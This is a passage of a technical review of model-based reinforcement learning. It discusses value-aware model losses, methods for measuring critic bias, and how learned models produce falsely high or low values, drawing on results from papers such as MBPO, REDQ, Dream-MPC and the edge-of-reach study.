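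On Hopper, VaGraM outperformed maximum likelihood with small networks and with many irrelevant features. With full-size networks, it matched MBPO on HalfCheetah and Walker but was unstable on Ant, where the value function's gradients varied sharply between states. These results are corrected for a bug that Voelcker and colleagues found in their code after publication.

In *λ-AC*, value-aware losses outperformed a purely predictive loss only on Humanoid-run, the hardest of three tasks. This fits the theory if the networks were too small for Humanoid. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, so a clean test has to vary network size on a single task.

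### Losses that select the wrong model

The usual value-aware losses can select a wrong model even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true dynamics. This happens when the model is stochastic, meaning that it samples its predictions from a distribution. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) call such losses *uncalibrated* in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. The problem affects IterVAML when it uses single samples, and also the loss of MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

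With one sample from the model and one from the environment, the expected loss is

E[(V(ŝ) − V(s′))²] = (E[V(ŝ)] − E[V(s′)])² + Var[V(ŝ)] + Var[V(s′)]

The first term is the error that the loss is meant to measure. The middle term is the variance of the model's predicted values, so training can lower the loss by making the model less random than the environment. The last term does not depend on the model.

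For example, suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The model can predict only these two states, and its one parameter is the probability it assigns to the valuable one.

| Model's probability of the valuable state | Expected value | Usual loss | Loss minus the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 6 | 48 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The usual loss is lower for the model that always predicts the valuable state, although that model overestimates the expected value by 4. If the true probability of the valuable state were 0.4, the loss would be lower for a model that always predicts the worthless state and so underestimates the expected value. The proposed correction, CVAML, subtracts an estimate of the model's variance, which requires at least two samples from the model for each transition.

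Deterministic models have no such variance. They can also be sufficient in a random environment if the state space is continuous, because under suitable conditions some single state has a value equal to the average value of the possible next states. In the example, that state would have a value of 6.

MuZero's loss has a second problem, because it trains the value function as well as the model. It pulls the value of the model's sampled state towards a target computed from the real next state. Even a perfect model can sample a state that differs from the real next state and has a different value. Subtracting the variance corrects the average value but not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using CVAML for the model and a standard Bellman-based loss for the value function.

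Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small random problems with a fixed policy. CVAML reliably gave the lowest value error except when the environment was almost deterministic. In larger tests on simulated humanoids and dogs, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoids but had less effect on the dogs. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator itself is deterministic. They suggest that randomness in the model makes its errors harder for the critic to exploit, but these results do not rule out other explanations.

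### What transition accuracy shows about exploitation

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a method for repairing exploitable models without collecting new demonstrations. The method shows a person pairs of alternative transitions from the states where an ensemble's predictions disagree most. The person picks the more realistic transition, and training raises its probability under the model relative to the other. The person judges realism rather than task success because someone judging success might prefer a route through a wall.

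In the experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics supplied the labels in place of people. On 10×10 mazes, 1,600 targeted labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, averaged over ten runs. The same number of labels on uniformly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. The paper's main experiments measure prediction error and ensemble disagreement, but not any policy's return, either in the model or in the maze.

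If every transition were correct, the model would match the maze and an agent could not exploit its dynamics. At 97.2% accuracy, whether an agent can exploit them depends on which transitions are wrong. In a maze with 100 open cells and four moves from each, about 11 of the 400 transitions would still be wrong, compared with about 50 before the repair. All 11 might lie in dead ends, or one might be a false opening like the gap in the delivery robot's model.

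The higher accuracy also does little to improve the worst-case guarantee. If the model's most probable outcome is wrong for even one transition, δ stays at 0.5 or more, so with ε = 1 the safe horizon is still at most about 2.4 steps.

One could test this directly by planning routes to many goals in the original and repaired models, comparing each with a route known to work, and counting how often the two routes rank in the opposite order in the real maze from the model's ranking.

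## How is value-estimation bias measured?

Value-estimation bias is the average difference between the return a critic predicts and the return the policy actually gets. An experimenter can read the prediction from the critic network, but has to run the policy in the environment to measure the actual return. The result depends on the states sampled, the length of each run and the quantity the critic learned to predict, so two careful measurements of the same critic can differ.

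### The estimator

Several later papers follow the procedure of Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*. That paper introduced REDQ, an agent that has no model and trains ten critics together. REDQ makes 20 critic updates per real step, a rate similar to MBPO's, and it learned at least as fast as MBPO on most of four simulated robots. Chen and colleagues measured bias to explain why other model-free agents did worse at the same update rate. The procedure is:

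1. Freeze the policy and the critic, and run the policy in the environment from several random initial states.
2. For every state and action visited, record the critic's estimate. If there are several critics, use their average.
3. Add up the discounted rewards from that point onwards.
4. Subtract this return from the critic's estimate.
5. Report the mean and the standard deviation of the differences.

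A single return may be far from the true value if the policy or the environment is random, but these deviations average out over many pairs.

Returns can change greatly during training, so Chen and colleagues also define a normalised bias:

normalised bias = (critic's estimate − true value) / |average true value|

The denominator is the average true value over state-action pairs sampled from the current policy. Every pair has the same denominator, so a single pair with a true value near zero does not distort the result.

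The standard deviation of the critic's errors matters because only uneven errors can change which action it rates highest. Suppose the true values of two actions are 100 and 90. If the critic underestimates the first by 10 and overestimates the second by 10, its average error is zero but it rates the wrong action higher.

Chen and colleagues found some experimental support for this. On Ant, an agent that averaged its critics had a mean bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's. On Humanoid, the same was true of SAC with 20 updates per step. Both agents had a larger spread of bias than REDQ and performed worse. The evidence is indirect because the spread covers only the actions the policy took, not the alternatives it rejected.

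The sign of the mean bias is a weaker guide to performance. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent whose bias moved from negative to positive during training without harming its performance.

Q-learning agents have no separate policy network, so the experimenter has to decide which policy to run. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) runs the policy that always takes the action with the highest current estimate. A 2016 method instead compared estimates made during training with the returns of the final policy. Suppose that halfway through training, a critic estimates a return of 100 and the current policy earns 90, and that the final policy earns 180. The critic overestimates the current policy's return by 10, but the 2016 method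 gives a difference of −80 because the policy later improved.

### How many pairs and how many runs

Chen and colleagues use one return for each state-action pair visited, so they never have to return the environment to an earlier state. Li and colleagues run the policy for 100 steps, draw 20 of the visited pairs and start 20 new runs from each, with a limit of 1,500 steps per run. Their method requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, and each measurement can take up to 600,000 environment steps, twice as many as MBPO needed to match SAC on Ant.

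Averaging repeated runs from one state-action pair reduces the noise in that pair's estimated return, while sampling more pairs shows more accurately how the critic's error varies. For example, suppose the critic's error has a standard deviation of 30 across pairs, and repeated returns from the same pair have a standard deviation of 40. With n independent pairs and m runs from each, the standard error of the mean bias is √(30²/n + 40²/(nm)). The measured standard deviation of the error across pairs is √(30² + 40²/m), which is above 30 because it includes noise in the returns.

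| Design | Total runs | Standard error of the mean | Measured spread (true value 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs, 20 runs each | 400 | 7.0 | 31 |
| 400 pairs, 1 run each | 400 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 pairs, 3 runs each | 3,000 | 1.2 | 38 |

For the same number of runs, 400 pairs give a much more precise mean than 20 pairs but greatly exaggerate the spread, because a single run per pair is not enough to estimate the noise in the returns and subtract it. The third design uses three runs per pair, which is enough. It gives the best estimates of both the mean and the spread, but takes 7.5 times as many runs.

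The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Neighbouring steps of an episode share most of their future rewards, so 400 pairs from one episode contain far less information than 400 pairs from separate episodes.

More pairs also do not reduce the variation between training runs. A very precise measurement of one trained agent still describes only that agent. Chen and colleagues trained five agents per algorithm with different random seeds, and Li and colleagues trained eight.

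### Splitting the bias into two parts

For an agent that learns from a model, the total bias does not show whether the critic or the model is at fault. Running the same policy in the model as well, from the same states and actions, splits the bias into two parts:

critic's estimate − environment return = (critic's estimate − model return) + (model return − environment return)

The second part is the return gap. For example, suppose the critic estimates a return of 250, and the policy earns 230 in the model and 180 in the environment. The bias is 70, of which 20 is the difference between the critic's estimate and the return in the model, and 50 is the return gap. The normalised bias is 70/180, or about 0.39.

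In this example, most of the bias would remain even if the critic predicted the model's returns perfectly. If the model return were 185, the return gap would be only 5, and the experimenter would look first at how the critic was trained.

The two parts can also cancel. If a critic estimates 180 when the model return is 230 and the environment return is 180, the bias is zero, because the critic's error relative to the model (−50) offsets the model's error relative to the environment (+50). Making the critic fit the model better would then increase the bias.

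The split is harder to interpret for agents such as MBPO. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a rollout must run for 459 steps before the remaining rewards total less than 1 after discounting, but MBPO's rollouts on Hopper are at most 15 steps long. A full-length model return can therefore contain large errors that never entered the critic's training data.

A shorter comparison avoids this problem. The experimenter runs the policy for 15 steps in both the model and the environment, then adds the critic's discounted estimate of the final state's value to the rewards from each run. The difference between the two totals shows how much the model changes the estimate over the rollout length the agent used. It doesn't measure the true return, because both totals rely on the critic.

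### Comparing the return gap with reference policies

A return gap of 50 could come from a model error that affects every policy about equally. To check whether the agent has exploited the model, an experimenter can also measure the gap for reference policies that were fixed beforehand and never optimised in that model. The table adds three possible reference policies to the example.

| Policy | Model return | Environment return | Return gap |
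|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised in the model | 230 | 180 | 50 |
| Reference A | 190 | 145 | 45 |
| Reference B | 160 | 155 | 5 |
| Reference C | 205 | 200 | 5 |

If A is typical of the reference policies, the model overestimates the value of them all, and optimisation has added little to the gap. B's gap is much smaller than the optimised policy's, which suggests that the optimised policy benefits from particular errors in the model. The optimised policy still outperforms B in the environment, so the model ranks the two correctly.

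Only the comparison with C reveals exploitation as defined earlier, because the optimised policy has the higher return in the model but C has the higher return in the environment. Such a reversal occurs when the optimised policy's return gap exceeds the other policy's by more than its lead in the model. Its gap is 45 larger than that of either B or C, which is more than its lead of 25 over C but less than its lead of 70 over B.

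The choice of reference policies affects the result. A policy that helped collect the training data will often have a small gap because the data cover the states it visits, while a policy that visits other states may have a large gap even if nobody optimised it in the model. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) similarly separates two sources of error for agents that learn values from a fixed dataset without a model: a shift away from the data, and repeated optimisation of a policy against the same flawed estimates.

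One way to separate these two causes is to train a second model on the same data with a different random seed. If only the model used to optimise the policy overestimates its return, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to that model. If both models overestimate the return, the test is inconclusive, because models trained on the same data can share errors that a policy can also exploit.

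### Pitfalls in measuring the return

The return includes all future rewards, but every run must stop after some number of steps, T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this omits at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) from the return. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 13.4 for T = 200 and about 0.004 for T = 1,000. The omission makes an accurate critic appear to overestimate. In the two-part split, it appears as critic error if the model run stops at the same step.

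Negative rewards reverse the effect. A pendulum that hangs motionless has a return of about −987 over an endless episode but only −855 over the usual 200 steps. A critic that correctly estimates −987 would therefore appear to underestimate by 132.

The problem is worse for pairs visited late in an episode. At step 150 of 200, only 50 steps remain, and the omitted rewards could be worth up to 60.5. The experimenter can discard late pairs or let the runs continue past the time limit. Neither is necessary when an episode ends because the agent can earn no more reward, for example after a robot falls.

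The measured return must also be the quantity that the critic learned to predict. Published learning curves usually show undiscounted returns. An agent that earns 1 at every step for 1,000 steps has an undiscounted return of 1,000, but its discounted return is about 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. Comparing the estimates of a critic trained on discounted returns with such a learning curve would therefore be meaningless.

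SAC's critic learns the value of future rewards plus an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. If the bonus averages 0.05 per step from the next action onwards and γ = 0.99, it adds about 5 to the critic's estimate. An accurate critic will then appear to overestimate by about 5 when compared with a return that leaves out the bonus. With continuous actions, the bonus can also be negative, which makes an accurate critic appear to underestimate.

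The REDQ results are affected by the entropy bonus because Chen and colleagues define bias against the standard discounted return, while the critic's training target includes the bonus. Their comparisons between SAC-based agents are less affected if the agents' bonuses are similar. An experimenter can avoid this mismatch by adding the bonus to the measured return. The policy should also sample its actions during the measurement, because SAC's critic estimates the value of the stochastic policy. Li and colleagues score their agents with deterministic actions, which is reasonable for measuring performance but doesn't match what the critic estimates.

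Normalisation can mislead when the average return is close to zero. An error of 5 gives a normalised bias of 0.005 for a pendulum with a return of −987, but 2.5 for one that starts almost balanced and has a return of −2. Adding a constant to the reward also changes the normalised bias. In the earlier example, an extra reward of 1 per step would raise all three values by 100. The bias would still be 70, but the normalised bias would fall from 0.39 to 0.25. Reporting the unnormalised bias as well makes such changes visible.

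Averaging can also hide large errors. If a critic overestimates half the pairs by 50 and underestimates the rest by 50, the mean bias is zero. The spread of the errors and the average absolute error both show these errors.

### Which states to sample

The standard procedure samples the states that the current policy visits. A critic can be accurate on those states and still fail to recognise better behaviour. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found this with the critic of TD-MPC2 on Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog has to run. TD-MPC2 normally chooses its actions by searching for good action sequences in a learned model.

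TD-MPC2 trained without this search had small value errors on its own episodes, but it performed worse. Its critic greatly underestimated the returns of episodes from a much stronger policy and gave nearly the same value to every one. Training with the search made these errors much smaller. Measuring bias only on the agent's own episodes would have missed these errors.

The timing of the measurement also matters. With the search, TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end, so a single measurement could have shown either overestimation or underestimation.

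Spieler and Behnke also report that episodes with lower returns tended to have larger absolute value errors, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.74 depending on how the agent chose its actions. This does not show that value errors caused the low returns, because the error is calculated from returns. A critic that gives similar estimates to every episode will therefore have its largest errors on unusually bad ones.

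### The exploitation check in *Dream-MPC*

*Dream-MPC* introduces a planner that takes a few action sequences from a policy and adjusts them to raise the return predicted by a learned model. The planner carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Because it directly optimises predicted returns, Spieler and Behnke checked whether it exploited the model.

One study compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum, using three random seeds and ten test episodes per seed. The differences were small, and the study cautiously concluded that the policy may not exploit the model. It suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step probably helped, and notes that models of other environments may be less accurate.

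The check is good evidence that the model did not predict large returns that these three agents failed to earn. It is informative because the agents averaged only 147 on a task with a maximum score of 1,000, so a badly exploited model could have predicted far more.

Three seeds are too few to show that exploitation is rare. If it occurred in half of all training runs, three independent runs would all be free of it one time in eight. The result also covers only one task and the version of the planner built on Dreamer, an existing agent that learns a world model from images.

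Without reference policies, the check cannot show whether the model ranks policies correctly. Suppose one policy earns 150 and another earns 140, while the model predicts 144 and 146. Both predictions are within 6 of the truth, but the order is reversed. If every policy's prediction were within 6, the policy the model ranks highest could earn at most 12 less than the best one. *Dream-MPC* measured the difference only for the trained agents, so the model could still greatly underestimate a better policy that the planner never tried.

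## How does training inside a model produce false values?

A critic's training target includes its own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in that estimate spreads to earlier states. An agent training in the environment tends to correct optimistic errors, because it visits the states it overrates, receives less reward than it estimated, and lowers the estimate. Training inside a model can break this correction, because the next state may not exist in the environment, or the agent may never act from it.

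### States that do not exist

In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) propose the *hallucinated value hypothesis*: an agent learns a worse policy if its simulated updates move the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. The agent may be unable to reach a simulated state, or may reach it too rarely to have much experience there. The critic's value estimate for such a state depends mostly on the critic's initialisation and how it generalises from other states.

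The test environment, *Borderworld*, is a 42 × 42 grid with a border that the agent cannot enter. The agent moves north, east, south or west and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at the centre. The agent's model is perfect except near the edge, where it predicts that the agent can move into the border. All values start at 1.

Suppose γ = 0.95 and the agent is next to the border, 20 steps from the goal. The reward arrives on the twentieth step, so heading for the goal is worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. In the model, a step west leads into the border, where the value is still 1, so the target for that step is 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The agent therefore prefers the border to the goal. It can never enter the border, so it never collects the experience that would lower the false value there, and each simulated update raises the value of the step west again.

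To isolate the cause, Aminmansour and colleagues compared versions of Dyna whose update targets come from different states. Most models predict the next state, but a *predecessor model* takes a state and an action and predicts the state that came before. An update moves the value of the simulated earlier state towards the value of the real later one, so if the earlier state doesn't exist, its false value does not spread.

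Running the model backwards for several steps can bring the problem back, because the chain may pass from a real square through a border square to another real square. The second real square's value then moves towards the border square's value. A multi-step update avoids this by adding up the rewards along the chain and using the value of the real square where the chain began.

| Version of Dyna | Can a real state's target come from a simulated state? | Result in Borderworld |
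|---|---|---|
| Forward model, one-step updates | Yes | Reward soon levelled off |
| Forward model, multi-step updates | Yes | Reward soon levelled off |
| Backward model, repeated one-step updates | Yes | Reward soon levelled off |
| Backward model, run for a single step | No | Much higher reward |
| Backward model, multi-step updates | No | Much higher reward |

The curves are averages over 30 runs of 250,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, the three failing versions gave high values to squares beside the border, although the only reward was at the centre. MBPO also runs its model forwards, so it moves the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

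Aminmansour and colleagues designed Borderworld to produce this failure, which depends as much on the initial values as on the model's flaw. If the values had started at 0, a step into the border would have looked worthless and the same flaw would have done little harm. They therefore repeated the comparison on three standard tasks, with learned models and random initial values. On Catcher (a simple game) and Puddleworld (a navigation task), the three Dyna versions that had failed in Borderworld did worse than Q-learning without a model. The backward model with multi-step updates did best of the Dyna versions. Retraining the model every 32 steps did not change this pattern on either task.

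Other results fit the hypothesis less well. On Cartpole, two of the three versions that had failed in Borderworld beat Q-learning. On Puddleworld, the single-step backward model did worse than Q-learning, even though its targets came only from real states. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that it spread information about rewards too slowly. The versions therefore differ in speed as well as in the source of their targets, and the standard tasks do not separate these effects as cleanly as Borderworld does.

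### Errors that compound

A forward model that runs for several steps takes its own predictions as input. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a minor flaw can ruin a whole rollout as a result. In the game *Shooter*, a spaceship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each bullet it fires, gains 10 for hitting a target, and gains another 10 if the bullet hits the bullseye's column. The bullseyes move from side to side. When one is at the centre of its target, the current screen does not show which way it is going, so a model whose only input is that screen cannot predict the bullseye's next position, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

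Talvitie found that this limitation made even the model with the lowest possible one-step error useless for planning, although the agent can score without hitting a bullseye. Once the model misplaced a bullseye, its next input was a screen unlike any in its training data. It made more errors on that screen, and within a few steps the targets tended to disappear.

A model can produce false values even when the reward function is correct. Talvitie assumes the agent knows the true rewards, so all the error in its values comes from the model's dynamics. If the targets have disappeared from a rollout, the reward function correctly deducts 1 point for a bullet that hits nothing. A shot that would earn 9 points in the game, before discounting, is then worth −1 in the rollout, and a planner that relies on such rollouts will not fire.

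Another model of the same capacity makes the same errors on real screens but recovers from them, because it still makes reasonable predictions when its input is flawed. One-step error on real data cannot distinguish the two models. Talvitie's method for training the second model, *Hallucinated Replay*, runs the model and the environment in parallel with the same actions. It gives the model its own flawed prediction as input and trains it to predict the environment's true next state.

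Talvitie also proves that this training objective, which measures the model's errors on its own predicted states, gives a tighter upper bound on the error in the model's values than one-step error does. The one-step bound assumes that a rollout never recovers from a wrong state, so with γ = 0.99 and long rollouts it weights each error up to 100 times as heavily as the new bound. The proof applies to deterministic environments and to policies whose actions don't depend on the state.

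In a random environment, Hallucinated Replay can train even a perfect model to make false predictions. Suppose a coin is tossed and then stays as it landed. In half of all parallel runs, the model's coin and the real coin land on different sides, and Hallucinated Replay would then train the model to predict that a coin showing tails turns into heads. Talvitie notes that the same objection applies to any training method that compares sampled rollouts from the model and the environment. A test in a random environment should therefore compare average returns or state distributions rather than single rollouts.

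### States at the end of a rollout

Short rollouts give errors less time to compound, but they can create false values even when the model makes no errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues found this in agents that learn from a fixed dataset (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). These agents start k-step rollouts from states in the dataset, much as MBPO does from its replay buffer. Some states are so far from the data that no policy can reach them before the last step.

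Sims and colleagues call these states *edge-of-reach*. Such a state appears as s′ in a target, but the rollout stops before the agent can act from it, so the critic uses its estimate for a state it has never trained on. Unlike a border square in Borderworld, an edge-of-reach state may be one the agent could visit in the environment.

The error shrinks little as it spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 at an edge-of-reach state adds about 96 to the value of the state four steps earlier. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the most inflated values, which lead to more edge-of-reach states. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the earlier ones can also raise the estimate at the edge, which raises the next targets further.

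A small experiment isolates this mechanism. The agent moves in a plane, and its next position is its current position plus its action. Rollouts use these true dynamics but last 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 training epochs, but the policy then began moving toward positions it had not tried. After about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states, its value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed. Sims and colleagues fixed the problem completely by supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

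They also ran a control with the true dynamics on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The agent, MOBILE, subtracts a penalty from its value targets where its model is uncertain. The table gives averages over six runs and includes RAVL, which Sims and colleagues designed to handle edge-of-reach states.

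| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The paper overstates the results when it says that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. MOBILE's scores collapsed on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets, but the largest drop on HalfCheetah was 22%.

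Besides making the model accurate, the control reduces MOBILE's penalty to zero, because the true dynamics have no uncertainty. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalty had been accidentally suppressing the values of edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data, where models tend to be uncertain. In support, they ran the basic procedure on Walker2d with a learned model and no penalty, and the values exploded there too. RAVL avoids the problem by training several critics and using the lowest of their estimates in each target. The estimates tend to differ for states on which the critics have never trained, so using the lowest counteracts the inflation.

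The simulated rewards were far too small to explain the exploding values, which exceeded 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a value that large would require a reward of about 10⁸ at every step. On the Walker2d medium-expert dataset, the average reward per step was 3.96 both in the model and under the true dynamics, which corresponds to a discounted return of about 400. The agent had therefore not found a flaw in the model that produced enormous rewards.

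Without these checks, an experimenter who saw exploding values would probably attribute them to model error and try to improve the model. On Walker2d, MOBILE would have performed far worse with a perfect model. If an agent fails in the true-dynamics control, the experimenter can repeat that control with full-length rollouts. If the agent then succeeds, the short rollouts caused the failure. If the agent succeeds in the original control, errors in the learned model are more likely to be the cause, as long as the control did not also switch off a penalty or change another setting.

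### Models trained to be pessimistic

Some methods guard against exploitation by making the model pessimistic. RAMBO, one of the best known, trains its model both to fit the recorded transitions and to lower the value of the current policy. A weight, λ, originally set to 0.0003, controls the importance of the second aim.

In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied this weight on nine datasets. On their main example, a HalfCheetah dataset, the value estimates showed no clear difference between weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005, so the original setting had little effect on them. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates diverged to very negative values, and at 0.1 the gradient of the pessimistic term also exploded and training collapsed. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this term pushes the model towards states where the critic's estimate falls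 sharply. Training the critic on those states can then lower its estimates further.

ROMI limits the pessimism by training the model to predict a next state whose value is close to the lowest value found within a distance ξ of the recorded next state. On the same dataset, raising ξ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the value estimates without making them collapse. This test covers a single dataset, and the evidence against RAMBO comes from the designers of ROMI, a competing method. The estimates alone do not show which ξ gives the least bias.

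A test has to record both overestimation and underestimation, because checking only for overestimation would miss RAMBO's failure at the higher weights. Underestimation can also be harder to correct. As Aminmansour and colleagues point out, an agent avoids actions with falsely low values, so it never collects the data that would correct the model's predictions about them.

### A failure with no single cause

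MBPO's failures on the DeepMind Control Suite show how hard it can be to trace false values to one mechanism. *Stealing That Free Lunch* found the same pattern in Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a Dyna-style agent whose policy, exploration method and model differ from MBPO's. ALM did not improve on the six tasks where MBPO had not improved at all, but a version of ALM without the simulated data performed well.

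Model error was an obvious possible cause of the failures. The paper expresses it as a percentage of the size of the correct prediction, so a model that predicted zero for every quantity would have an error of 100%. Errors settled well below 25% on the six Gym tasks. They settled above 100% on the Control Suite's hopper tasks, even on the training data, and above 25% on the other failing tasks. Raising the share of simulated data in each training batch lowered the final return on both tasks tested, and on humanoid-stand even a small share severely hurt performance.

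The paper then tested several possible causes and remedies:

| Suspected cause | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor settings | 174 combinations of settings, in 441 runs on two tasks | No consistent improvement |
| Errors in the learned model | True dynamics in place of the model | Learning improved, but MBPO did not consistently beat SAC on four of six tasks |
| Diverging critic | Layer normalisation, which limits the critic's output | Less divergence, but still no consistent advantage over SAC |
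| Model network losing its ability to learn | Model reset every 20,000 steps | No improvement |
| Policy and critic losing their ability to learn | Both reset every 20,000 steps | Large gains on two quadruped tasks, a smaller one on humanoid-walk and none on the other tasks |

The true-dynamics control shows that model errors were a cause of the failure, but not the only one. Without these errors, MBPO could learn on tasks where it had previously made no progress. The resets helped on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better than MBPO on most of them. An edge-of-reach effect is another possible cause, because MBPO used one-step rollouts here, so every simulated transition was the last of its rollout. Unlike an offline agent, however, MBPO can later visit the states where those rollouts ended.

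The evidence about the critic is harder to interpret because the paper compares MBPO's value estimates with SAC's, not with the returns of MBPO's own policy. MBPO's estimates were far below SAC's on some tasks, while on the quadruped tasks the simulated data increased overestimation. The extreme underestimation was much less pronounced with the true dynamics, which suggests that model errors were its main cause. However, the very low estimates may have been accurate if MBPO's policy got almost no return.

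The paper also overstates its results when it concludes that simulated data made learning less efficient on all 15 Control Suite tasks, because MBPO matched SAC on some of them. Not all Dyna-style agents fail on the suite, since DreamerV3, which also learns from simulated experience, performs very well there.

Differences between the benchmarks may explain part of the gap. For example, Gym usually ends an episode when a robot falls, while the Control Suite lets it continue. *Stealing That Free Lunch* cites an earlier experiment that removed only this rule from Gym's Hopper. MBPO then failed but ALM still learned, although ALM fails on the Control Suite's Hopper. On Walker, MBPO did relatively well in both benchmarks, so the missing rule cannot explain the whole gap. The benchmarks also differ in joint damping for some robots and in how they compute motion, but the paper does not test the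 effect of either.

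## What happens when the model is too small for the environment?

MBPO's failures on the Control Suite were hard to explain because several possible causes were present at once. An experimenter can isolate one cause, too little model capacity, by replacing the usual model with a smaller network and keeping the environment, the reward and the rest of the agent the same. Withholding data would also make the model worse, but the agent would correct those errors as it collected more data, whereas errors due to too little capacity remain however much data it has.

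In a Dyna loop, the training data also stay the same only if the experimenter fixes them in advance.

### A cart-pole in the wind

*Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) is an early study with fixed data. The three adjustable numbers in their model of cart-pole were the mass of the cart and the mass and length of the pole. The simulator also had a downward wind, which these numbers cannot describe. They made the model class fit the environment less and less well by strengthening the wind rather than shrinking the model. The agent trained and acted in the same wind, so there was no dynamics shift.

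With a wind force of 0.2, more training data helped only the model with enough capacity to use it. The maximum-likelihood model led to an average reward of 171 after both 50 and 20,000 episodes of training data, while a planner with the true dynamics earned about 447. A much larger model, a table of transition probabilities, improved from 52 to 248 over the same range and matched the true dynamics after about 50,000 episodes.

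Joseph and colleagues also tried another way of choosing the three numbers. Their algorithm computes a policy for each candidate model and estimates that policy's return by joining recorded transitions into artificial episodes. It then keeps the model whose policy has the highest estimated return, even if another model predicts better. The table shows average rewards after 10,000 episodes.

| Wind force | Model chosen by likelihood | Model chosen by estimated return | True dynamics |
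|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| 0.1 | 453 | 446 | 464 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 283 | 384 |

At a wind force of 0.3, some model in the three-number class yields a policy that earns a return of 385. The limits of the class therefore reduce the return by at most about 28 points, while choosing the model by likelihood reduces it by another 342. A low return with a small model does not by itself show that the class lacks a useful model.

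A second task shows that the mix of data matters even when the amount does not. In mountain car, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Joseph and colleagues added another valley with different dynamics on the far side from the goal, and gave the model one set of parameters for both. A model with enough capacity could have fitted both valleys, but this one, fitted by maximum likelihood, had to compromise between them, and the car never reached the goal. When they removed the data from the irrelevant valley, the same model class performed as well as the true dynamics.

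They also tested the method on a physical system, a plate that had to stay upright in flowing water. The cart-pole model chosen by estimated return from 45 minutes of recorded data kept the plate upright for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials. The model chosen by likelihood averaged 0.8 seconds.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that its iterative method finds a near-optimal policy even when the environment is outside the model class, provided that the exploration data are good and some model in the class achieves low training error. If model capacity is cut severely, the class may contain no such model.

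### From helping to harming on Acrobot

Abbas and colleagues varied the size of the model itself. Their task was Acrobot, a two-link pendulum loosely based on a gymnast on a high bar. The agent extended DQN, a model-free method that learns action values with a neural network, by adding *model-based value expansion* (MVE). For each update, MVE works as follows:

1. It takes a recorded state and action and simulates a few steps in the model.
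2. For each rollout length h, it adds the rewards from the first h steps to the critic's estimate of the value after them.
3. It averages these targets and moves the critic's estimate for the original state and action towards the average.

The agent knew the true reward function, so any error in the simulated part of a target came from the model's dynamics. The model was a deterministic network with one hidden layer, trained to minimize squared error throughout the run.

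MVE could learn faster than DQN when its model had 128 or 64 hidden units, but a model with 16 or 4 units could do catastrophic damage to learning. DQN is what remains when the agent ignores its model, so the smallest models were worse than no model. Abbas and colleagues found similar results with critics of four different sizes, so the pattern probably didn't depend on one choice of critic.

The experiment shows that planning with an inadequate model can harm an agent's performance. It did not measure whether the critic overestimated or underestimated returns.

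### Why ensembles miss this error

The networks in an ensemble can make similar predictions and still be wrong if all of them are too small. If the true next value of a feature is 10 and three small networks predict 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, the variance of the predictions is less than 0.01, but the squared error of their average is 9.

Abbas and colleagues instead trained a network to predict both a mean μ and a variance v for each input, a method called *heteroscedastic regression*. The loss for a true value y is

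L = (y − μ)²/(2v) + ½ log v

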